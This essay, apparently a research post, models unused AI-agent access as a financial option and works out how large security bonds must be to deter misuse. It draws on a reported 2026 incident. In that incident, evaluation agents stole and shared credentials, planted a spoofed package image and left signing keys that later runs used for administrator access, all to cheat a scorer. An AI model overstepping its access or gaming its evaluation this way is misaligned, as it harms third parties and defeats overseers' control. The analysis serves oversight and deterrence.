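The agent that found the user credentials on 10 July posted them on the message board for others to use. Another agent later took a different Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. If an auditor had kept a separate tally for each run and closed it when the run ended, the auditor would have recorded the theft of that credential in one tally and the reading of the rows in another, with nothing to connect them.

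Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Some agents also passed their work on to other agents. About ten hours after starting the main board, the agent that created it learned that a newer agent had the same task and a much larger budget left. It sent over its notes, reasoning that the newer agent "can take over research". The newer agent later directed work by hundreds of other agents.

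An agent's access would normally expire with its run, whatever the date on the credential. Passing it on removes that limit. Let P be the probability that the access itself survives another day, r the probability that the run does, and t the probability that a run which ends has passed its access to another. The probability that somebody can still use the access tomorrow is

P × [r + (1 − r)t].

If P is 0.95 and r is 0.5, access that nobody passes on stays usable for an average of 1.9 days, counting the first. If t is 0.9, the average rises to 10.3 days. These inputs are invented, but they show how a per-run tally can greatly understate how long an option lasts, even if it records the length of each run correctly.

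Sharing access also gives each holder a reason to act before a careless one loses it for everyone. The agents tried to prevent this by assigning owners to shared resources and letting other agents call for a hold or a veto. One agent that wanted to replace another agent's missing file announced a countdown and acted only when nobody objected. Another allowed just 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan and went ahead when none came.

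### Options on options

On 10 July the agents had ordinary users' credentials that anyone could have found online, which helped them run code on a Hugging Face production worker the next day. From that worker they obtained production credentials, which they used to reach larger parts of the company's systems and eventually its private source code. OpenAI reports that the agents took less than 13 hours to go from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of computers managed together.

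An option whose payoff is another option is called a compound option in finance. It can be valuable even when the access it leads to is also worth nothing in a static tally. Suppose a login opens a server that contains nothing of value in itself but has a 20% chance of storing the credential to the empty account. That credential was worth $76,000. Using the login costs an expected $5,000, on top of the $50,000 for using the credential. If the holder uses the login today, it is worth

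0.2 × $76,000 − $5,000 = $10,200.

The holder can do better by waiting to see whether the $1m arrives in the account. Assume that the login and the credential have an 80% chance of still working next month, and that the owner would replace both together. The login is then worth

0.8 × 0.1 × (0.2 × $950,000 − $5,000) = $14,800.

Waiting adds $4,600 because the holder usually avoids paying the $5,000.

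The fifth signature at Ronin also had no value alone, but there an attacker needed all five at once. At Hugging Face each step led to the next, so the value of access that looked minor on 10 July depended on where it might lead. Most such chains presumably end early. One of the GPT-5.6 agents obtained temporary credentials from a production worker, tried to use them to reach more of the system, and failed.

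Starting on 9 July, agents placed their own software image in the package store under the name of a trusted one. This gave them an option, because their code could run in another workload if it fetched the image. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload did. The agents couldn't exercise the option at will, since they had to wait for a workload to request the image. Wijk and colleagues describe agents trying to trigger such a request, but never saw them succeed. The image's value therefore depended partly on when OpenAI started and restarted workloads, which nobody could infer by examining the image.

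### Access that survived the run

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. The 11 agents they identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. The remaining agents still had the shared credentials and kept using Hugging Face's systems for another day. Late on 12 July, they used a key to the company's internal network that an agent had taken about 27 hours earlier, and then copied private source code.

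The clearest case of inherited access began on 13 July, when agents took a signing key for the package store that let them create administrator credentials. On 19 July a different internal model, in a separate run, found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the store that anyone with access could read. It used them to gain administrator access. Agents then used that access to reach OpenAI's cloud systems, where they read 956 stored secrets the same day. A tally of the new run's access at its start would have shown no administrator access, and the tallies for the 13 July runs might already have been closed.

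Several other items were built to last longer than the runs that created them. The access tokens created on 9 July were valid for a year. Agents tried to use them to gain administrator access but failed. OpenAI cut off the evaluation environment's access to the package store on 20 July, when the tokens still had more than 11 months left.

The 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI removed that day gave little more access than one would have. The extra accounts mainly made it more likely that some access would survive a partial clean-up. The key material was an even better backup, because anyone who found it could have created new administrator credentials. Deleting all 22 accounts without replacing the key would therefore have achieved very little.

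A ledger can also overstate what agents hold by counting options that have expired. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, so those two no longer opened anything. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published four days earlier, announced that the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had taken them. Some agents kept track of expired credentials themselves. After Hugging Face shut the agents out, one reported on the message board that a database credential had stopped working.

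### Agents that wanted a better score

The agents were trying to do well in a test and had no evident plan to save access for a crisis or a rich victim, so it may seem strange to call any of this an option. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI told the public the agents acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's similar conclusion that the whole intrusion was, from the agent's point of view, an attempt to cheat the evaluation.

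The accounts differ on how the agents hoped to cheat. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many agents already believed their tasks were impossible.

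Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, tagged 97 of them as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. An agent could have several motives, so these figures overlap. The investigators had no time to check the tags carefully. The tags are decent evidence that the scorer mattered to nearly all of the agents, but 66 is a rough figure for the interest in general-purpose access.

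That interest matters because access can be worth gaining before anyone knows how they will use it. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the incident, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

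In a few recorded cases, agents deliberately held back from using access they had. According to OpenAI's list of events, agents found a private key to Hugging Face's source code on 11 July and flagged it for later use. Early on 13 July, agents with a working way to take control of OpenAI's package store waited less than six hours for a signal from other agents. They were coordinating, not watching for higher stakes. Another agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it for that, citing "huge ethical risks".

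These delays are short, and the objection is largely right about what the agents wanted. They usually used new access within hours. But Axelrod and Iliev's model would predict much the same of a patient, calculating holder in their position, because an agent whose run may end tomorrow has little reason to wait. Quick use therefore can't show whether the agents would have saved access if their runs had lasted for months.

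The objection concerns how these agents would use the access, but the value of access also depends on who else might get it. The agents' motives did not limit what the key material from 13 July could be used for on 19 July. The later agents had the same narrow purpose of working on an evaluation, yet they ended up with access to far more of OpenAI's systems than the task required.

### What the access was worth, and to whom

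The access may have been worth nothing to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but held back because they expected a further check on how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. If so, the agents could have received full marks without breaking into Hugging Face, and they attacked it only because they misunderstood the scoring.

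A thief or a hostile state would have valued the same access very differently.

| Access | Worth to the evaluation agents | Possible worth to a later holder |
|---|---|---|
| A key that could delete Hugging Face's machines | None for that purpose, since the agent declined to use it | A threat to support a ransom demand |
| Private source code, and the ability to change some of it | Possible clues about the scorer | Flaws to exploit, or a way to reach Hugging Face's users |
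| Credentials for the company's internal messaging | A possible source of information | Business secrets, or a way to impersonate staff |
| Key material left in OpenAI's package store | None once their runs had ended | Administrator access, as on 19 July |

The right-hand column is hypothetical except for the last entry. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications, and the agents' change to its source code never went into use. Nobody has priced the access, and the going rates for stolen access would give only a weak lower bound on its value.

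A bond has to cover what a key is worth to whoever holds it later. An agent interested only in its score may give a key away for nothing, as these agents did repeatedly, while one that wants money can sell it for up to what the buyer expects to gain. A bond based on the benefit to the agents of July 2026 might have been close to zero, even though the key would have been just as valuable to the next holder.

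If an outsider could get a key only by accident, its value to that outsider should be multiplied by the chance of this happening while the key still works, rather than counted in full. A key worth $1m to a thief who has a 5% chance of finding it adds $50,000. If the agent can hand the key over deliberately, the 5% no longer applies, and the whole $1m is relevant.

A bond also works only if the right party stands to lose it. A thief who finds an abandoned key loses nothing if the bond belongs to the agent that left the key there. The agent loses nothing either if it got its bond back when its run ended. A bond for the runs of 13 July would therefore have had to stay in place until somebody replaced the signing key, and the agent would have had to forfeit it for leaving the key behind as well as for using it.

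## How large a bond must be when access is unused

A bond deters defection when the expected forfeiture exceeds the gain. When an agent holds access it hasn't used, nobody knows the gain at the time they set the bond, and the agent can wait until the gain is large. A bond big enough to stop the agent from defecting today may therefore only delay the defection.

### The bond as a strike price

In Axelrod and Iliev's model there is no bond, so a holder who uses its access risks only the access itself. The extension below is not theirs, and it makes two changes. The holder's gain from using the access falls from s to s − b, where b is the expected forfeiture. Stealth is zero, on the assumption that an owner who notices a theft changes the keys, even if nobody can prove who the thief was. The value of the access at the start of a year becomes

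V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) − b] / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) wP].

The holder acts when s − b is at least wPV, the value of keeping the access for another year. The full strike price is therefore b + wPV, the expected forfeiture plus the value the holder gives up by not waiting.

The table uses the same fair die as before, with w = 0.9 and P = 0.8. The last column is the chance that the holder uses the access before losing it.

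| Expected forfeiture b | Best threshold | Value of the access | Full strike price | Chance of eventual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.95 | 2.84 | 91% |
| 1 | 4 | 3.13 | 3.25 | 83% |
| 3.5 | 5 | 1.28 | 4.42 | 71% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.42 | 5.30 | 50% |
| 6 | No profitable use | 0 | 6.00 | 0% |

At b = 5, for example, the holder waits for a six. Each year it has a one-in-six chance of rolling a six and, if it doesn't, an 80% chance of keeping the access, so the chance that it ever uses the access is (1/6)/(1 − 0.8 × 5/6), or 50%.

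An expected forfeiture of 3.5, the average stakes, would take all the profit from a holder that had to act on a fixed date. At the same forfeiture, a holder that can choose its date still defects 71% of the time. Preventing use altogether requires an expected forfeiture of six, the largest possible stakes. The holder would then break even when the stakes are six, so a cautious owner would ask for slightly more.

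A small bond may not reduce the owner's losses. Suppose the owner loses whatever the holder takes. With no bond, the holder defects 91% of the time and takes 4.5 on average when it does, for an expected loss of 4.09. With a bond of b = 1, it defects 83% of the time but takes 5 on average, and the expected loss rises slightly, to 4.17. The owner is better off with this bond only if it receives the forfeited money.

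The bond also partly offsets its own effect on the full strike price. Raising b from 0 to 5 increases that price by only 2.46, because the bond makes the access less valuable, so the holder has less to lose by using it.

### The chance of losing the bond

The table lists expected forfeitures, so the bond must be larger than the listed figure whenever some defections go unpunished. If half of all defections lead to forfeiture, an expected forfeiture of 6 requires a bond of 12.

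*AgentCity* bases its minimum stake on the chance of detection. Its figures for that chance range from about zero to about one, depending on the misconduct and the check. The last column below applies its figures to the die, with largest stakes of 6.

| Misconduct | Check | Chance of detection | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the right format with a subtly wrong meaning | Comparing digital fingerprints of the output | About 0 | No bond is enough |
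| The same | Having several agents do the task | 33–67% | 9–18 |
| The same | Human review | 70–90% | 6.7–8.6 |
| Manipulating the use of computing resources | Human review | 20–40% | 15–30 |

Better detection can therefore make the required bond much smaller. The party that seizes the bond must also be independent of the party that would lose it. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) show in *Too Late to Slash* that confiscation does not necessarily deter a group that controls whether its own stake is seized.

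### Bonds and expiry dates

Making access expire sooner lowers Persistence, which gave the holder a reason to act at once in the earlier examples. A bond changes that incentive. The table compares the chance of eventual use at two levels of Persistence.

| Expected forfeiture b | Chance of use if P = 0.8 | Chance of use if P = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 100% |
| 1 | 83% | 85% |
| 3.5 | 71% | 53% |
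| 5 | 50% | 18% |

If the owner shortens the life of the access this much without requiring a bond, the agent is certain to defect, although each theft is smaller on average. With a bond whose expected forfeiture is 5, most rolls are not worth taking, and the access usually expires before a six comes up. Bonds and expiry dates complement each other because the bond makes ordinary thefts unprofitable while the expiry date limits how long the agent can wait for an unusually valuable one.

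### What a clean record shows

An agent that has never misused its access may be honest, or may be waiting for higher stakes. Axelrod and Iliev compare timing a cyberattack to using a double agent, who may be worth holding back for an important event. Until then, the enemy sees a source that behaves well.

A clean record is weaker evidence of honesty when the bond is larger. Suppose half of all agents are honest, the other half defect whenever they would gain from it, and one agent has kept working access for five years without misusing it. With no bond, a dishonest agent would have defected in any year it rolled three or more, which leaves only a 0.4% chance of lasting five years. The agent is therefore almost certainly honest. At b = 5, a dishonest agent defects only on a six and has a 40% chance of a clean record, so the probability that the agent is honest rises only from 50% to 71%.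 If b is above 6, dishonest agents never defect and the probability stays at 50%.

Waiving a bond because the agent behaved well under it would therefore be a mistake, since the better the bond works, the less that behavior shows about what the agent would do without it.

The stakes in each year matter too. If the owner knows that the die never showed a six in those five years, the record at b = 5 is no evidence of honesty. A single year with a six and no theft would prove the agent honest, at least in the model. An owner could try to create such a year with a decoy account, but this works only if the agent can't tell it's a decoy.

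Gatta and colleagues find another reason for caution about good records. A better reputation gives an agent more future business to lose, but it also attracts more money that the agent could steal today. When the second effect is stronger, the temptation to defect grows with reputation. In their model, if reputation changes very slowly, this happens when

(θ − κ)(1 − β) − f + aκ > 0,

where θ is the share of its business the agent can steal, κ the stake as a share of that business, f the fee for honest work, a the cost of tying up a unit of stake for one period, and β the weight on the next period's income. In one of their examples, θ is 0.7, f is 0.06, a is 0.03 and β is 0.9. With no stake the expression is 0.01, so temptation rises with reputation. It becomes negative once the stake exceeds about 14% of the agent's business.

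### When to return the bond

If an agent gets its bond back while its access still works, the expected forfeiture b falls to zero. In the die example, lowering b from 5 to zero raises the value of the access from 0.42 to 3.95 and lowers the threshold from six to three.

An agent that knows the release date will plan for it. In the last year before release, using the access on a six earns only 1, while waiting for the bond to be returned is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 3.95, or 2.84, so the agent does nothing, whatever the die shows. For the same reason, it does not act in any of the last four years before release, and it builds a clean record while the owner is deciding whether to trust it. With one year to go, the chance that it eventually defects is 73%, compared with 50% under a bond that never ends.

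Proof-of-stake blockchains face the same problem when validators leave. A validator could break the rules and withdraw its stake before anyone noticed, so Ethereum locks the stake for a further period to give time to detect and report misconduct, according to eth2book.info's *Part 3*. This delay lasts about 27 hours after the validator clears the exit queue, according to beaconcha.in's *understanding validator queues*. A slashed validator waits at least 36 days, during which, according to eth2book.info, it can face a further, much larger penalty.

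Other chains are slower. *SoK: Design Choices in Tendermint BFT Consensus* (2026) describes fixed waits of several weeks, and an alternative design that releases the stake once the Bitcoin blockchain has recorded the withdrawal deeply enough and no evidence of double-signing has appeared there. On the forum of EigenLayer, a service for reusing Ethereum stake, *Stake Guarantee Window* puts the general rule as an inequality:

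guarantee period ≤ min(withdrawal delay, deallocation delay).

Deallocation means that a stake stops backing a particular task. If either delay were shorter than the period the stake is meant to cover, the staker could escape punishment.

For a foothold, the corresponding rule is that the bond should be held after access ends for as long as misuse takes to detect. Twenty-seven hours would be far too short, because an intruder in a company network may leave little to find, whereas double-signing leaves two conflicting signatures as proof. If detection happens at a constant rate with a median of 14 days, the figure from Mandiant's investigations, and an agent defects on the last day of its access, the misuse would be detected within 27 hours about 5% of the time and within 36 days 83% of the time. With the 122-day median for espionage, it would be detected within 36 days only 18% of the time.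 For an expected forfeiture of 6, a bond held for 36 days would have to be about 7 with the 14-day median and 32 with the 122-day median.

Delay alone is not enough if the access never ends. Former validators keep their old signing keys. *Weak subjectivity*, a page on ethereum.org, explains that if a third of all validators withdrew their stake and went on signing, they could build a chain that conflicts with the real one and mislead a computer that had been offline. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (2026) also finds that validators who care only about profit will sell their signatures for any positive amount once they have their stake back. Some designs rely on honest validators to erase their old keys, but the paper notes that a profit-seeking validator has no reason to do so.

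The remedy is to make the old keys worthless. Consensys' *Weak subjectivity* explains that a computer rejects a validator's votes if it has a record of that validator withdrawing its funds. An owner can apply the same rule to an AI agent by revoking its access, checking that the revocation worked, and only then starting the countdown to the bond's return. If the agent may have copied its access or passed it to another agent, the owner also has to replace the keys.

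Long delays burden some honest participants more than others. *Optimizing Exit Queues for Proof-of-Stake Blockchains* (2024) gives the example of a validator who urgently needs cash to cover a loan elsewhere. If all validators were equally impatient, a first-come-first-served queue would be best, with the amount released in each period depending on earlier withdrawals. Because they differ, the paper favours letting some pay to skip ahead. An honest agent with a foothold can shorten its wait without paying for priority, by giving back access it no longer needs so that the countdown starts earlier.

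### One-period tests and long-run policies

The usual way to size a stake is to ask whether an agent would gain by defecting in the current period. Gatta and colleagues call the stake at which it would stop gaining a "myopic staking threshold", and warn that this one-period test does not give the agent's best long-run policy. An agent that defects also loses future income, or at least has to rebuild its reputation before it can earn that income again.

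In their example, with a restart cost equal to 5% of the largest possible volume of business, an agent at that volume needs a stake of about 61% of its business under the one-period test. Under their long-run formula, it needs only about 8% if reputation changes very slowly. The agent's future fees are worth 54% of its current business before the cost of staking, so the prospect of losing them provides most of the deterrence.

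An agent earns no fees from a leftover permission. If it misuses one and someone traces the theft to it, it may lose other work, but that loss may be small if it can return under a new name. The 8% figure is therefore a poor guide to unused access, because the agent may have only the bond and the access itself to lose.

One-period tests can also make a stake look safer than it is. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies companies that stake money on running a particular AI model for their customers. A company can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. The system checks a random sample of answers and takes only a fraction of the stake when it detects a substitution.

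Suppose a company has staked $1,000 and saves $2 by cheating on an answer. The system checks 1% of answers and takes 20% of the stake when it finds cheating, so the expected penalty is also $2 and the stake just passes the one-period test. But after one penalty the stake falls to $800 and the expected penalty to $1.60, while cheating still saves $2, so each penalty makes further cheating more profitable.

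Shang and colleagues applied both tests to three such services, using estimates of their actual terms. All three passed the one-period test but failed the long-run one, where constant cheating would raise a provider's income by between 1.5% and 8%. These gains were calculated rather than observed in real frauds. Taking the whole stake at the first offence would close the gap between the two tests, because the relationship would end there.

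The two studies have opposite implications because they differ on what a defector keeps. Gatta and colleagues' agent loses most of its business, while Shang and colleagues' provider continues operating with less at risk. The die extension assumes that the defector keeps nothing. If the access instead had a Stealth of 0.4 and the owner never demanded a new bond, an agent that defected once would have a 40% chance of keeping unbonded access worth 5.77. Full deterrence would then require an expected forfeiture of 6 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 8.1.

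### Stakes without a known maximum

Unlike a die roll, many real stakes have no obvious limit, so a bond set by the largest stakes seen so far may be much too small. The skewed payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, for example, average 10.5. If the expected forfeiture is also 10.5, the holder waits for a 32 and the access is worth 8.96, or 85% of the average stakes. With the ordinary die, an expected forfeiture equal to the average left the access worth only 37% of the average. Full deterrence takes about three times the average stakes with the skewed payoffs, compared with 1.7 times with the ordinary die. If the stakes had no maximum, no finite bond would deter the holder completely.

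The owner can often limit how much access is worth by capping what it can reach. The credential limited to $10,000 a year, with a Stealth of 0.4, was worth at most $15,625 to any holder. An expected forfeiture of that amount would remove the profit from using it, however much money the account behind it came to hold. The cap must cover everything the agent can reach by combining its access, since at Ronin four signatures were worth nothing without a fifth.

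Some access has no useful cap. A key to a power station's controls may move no money, but a hostile government might value the damage the key makes possible at more than any sum an agent's owner could post. A bond is unsuitable for such access, and the owner is better off not leaving the access in place.

### The cost to honest agents

A full bond may cost honest agents more than they earn. Gatta and colleagues find that even an agent that is always honest puts less effort into its work as the required stake rises, because the cost of staking makes extra business less profitable. They also warn of "over-staking", where the stake costs more than the fee for honest work and the policy could start to encourage defection, but they leave that case for future research.

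In their example, an agent earns a fee of 6% of its business and staking costs it 3% of the stake, so honest work stops paying once the stake is more than twice the business. If the agent can steal 70% of its business and forfeits its stake after only a third of thefts, a bond large enough to deter theft would have to be 2.1 times the business, and honest agents would leave.

Honest agents would probably also leave before dishonest ones. Both pay the same cost of capital, but an agent that plans to defect gets an extra benefit from access, worth 1.28 at b = 3.5 and 0.42 at b = 5 in the die example. A partial bond can therefore drive out honest agents whose income doesn't quite cover its cost, while agents waiting for a payoff large enough to justify defecting stay. This problem disappears only when the bond is large enough to make the option worthless.

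Paying interest on the bond would reduce its cost, as Gatta and colleagues suggest, and so would asking for less access. For the Axie DAO's forgotten permission, a full bond in March 2022 would have been about $552m, costing about $28m a year at 5%. No sensible organisation would pay that for a permission it had stopped needing the previous December. The expense is a serious objection to bonding access that an agent uses every day, but for unused access it is partly an advantage, because it gives the holder a reason to hand the access back. A direct charge for holding access would have the same effect without tying up capital.

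### Agents that do not value money

All these calculations assume that the agent minds losing the bond. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision. In 240 runs on 60 tasks with two language models, describing incentives in the prompt did not detectably change how often the models succeeded. Using more resources, such as a stronger model or more reasoning time, raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

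This is only indirect evidence about bonds, because Su measured success at assigned tasks, not defection. A model that can't try harder may still be able to refrain from stealing. The improvement from extra resources also doesn't show that the models wanted them, since more computing power helps an agent whether or not it wants more.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face responded to the prospect of a penalty when they held back their answers because they feared a further check. They stood to lose their score, and a bond in dollars might have had no effect on them. The expected check also didn't make them honest, since many looked for information about the scorer instead.

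Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents as they do on people, because the agents act very fast and their decisions are hard to interpret. He calls for new legal and technical infrastructure, including rules on liability. If he is right, a bond has to work through the person or company that runs the agent and would lose the money.

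Unlike a thief, an operator usually has nothing to gain from the defection and must decide how much to spend on preventing it. Suppose that revoking leftover keys costs $2,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of forfeiture from 5% to 1%. Revoking them saves the operator money if the bond is above $50,000, even if an agent could steal $1m with those keys. A bond on a careless operator can therefore be much smaller than the largest possible theft. An operator that might use the agent to steal is in the same position as the holder in the die example and needs a full bond.

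The operator must also be able to foresee the risk. OpenAI let its evaluation continue after the 27 June alert, although it already had strong reasons not to let its agents break into another company. A bond would have helped only if it had led someone to take that alert more seriously.
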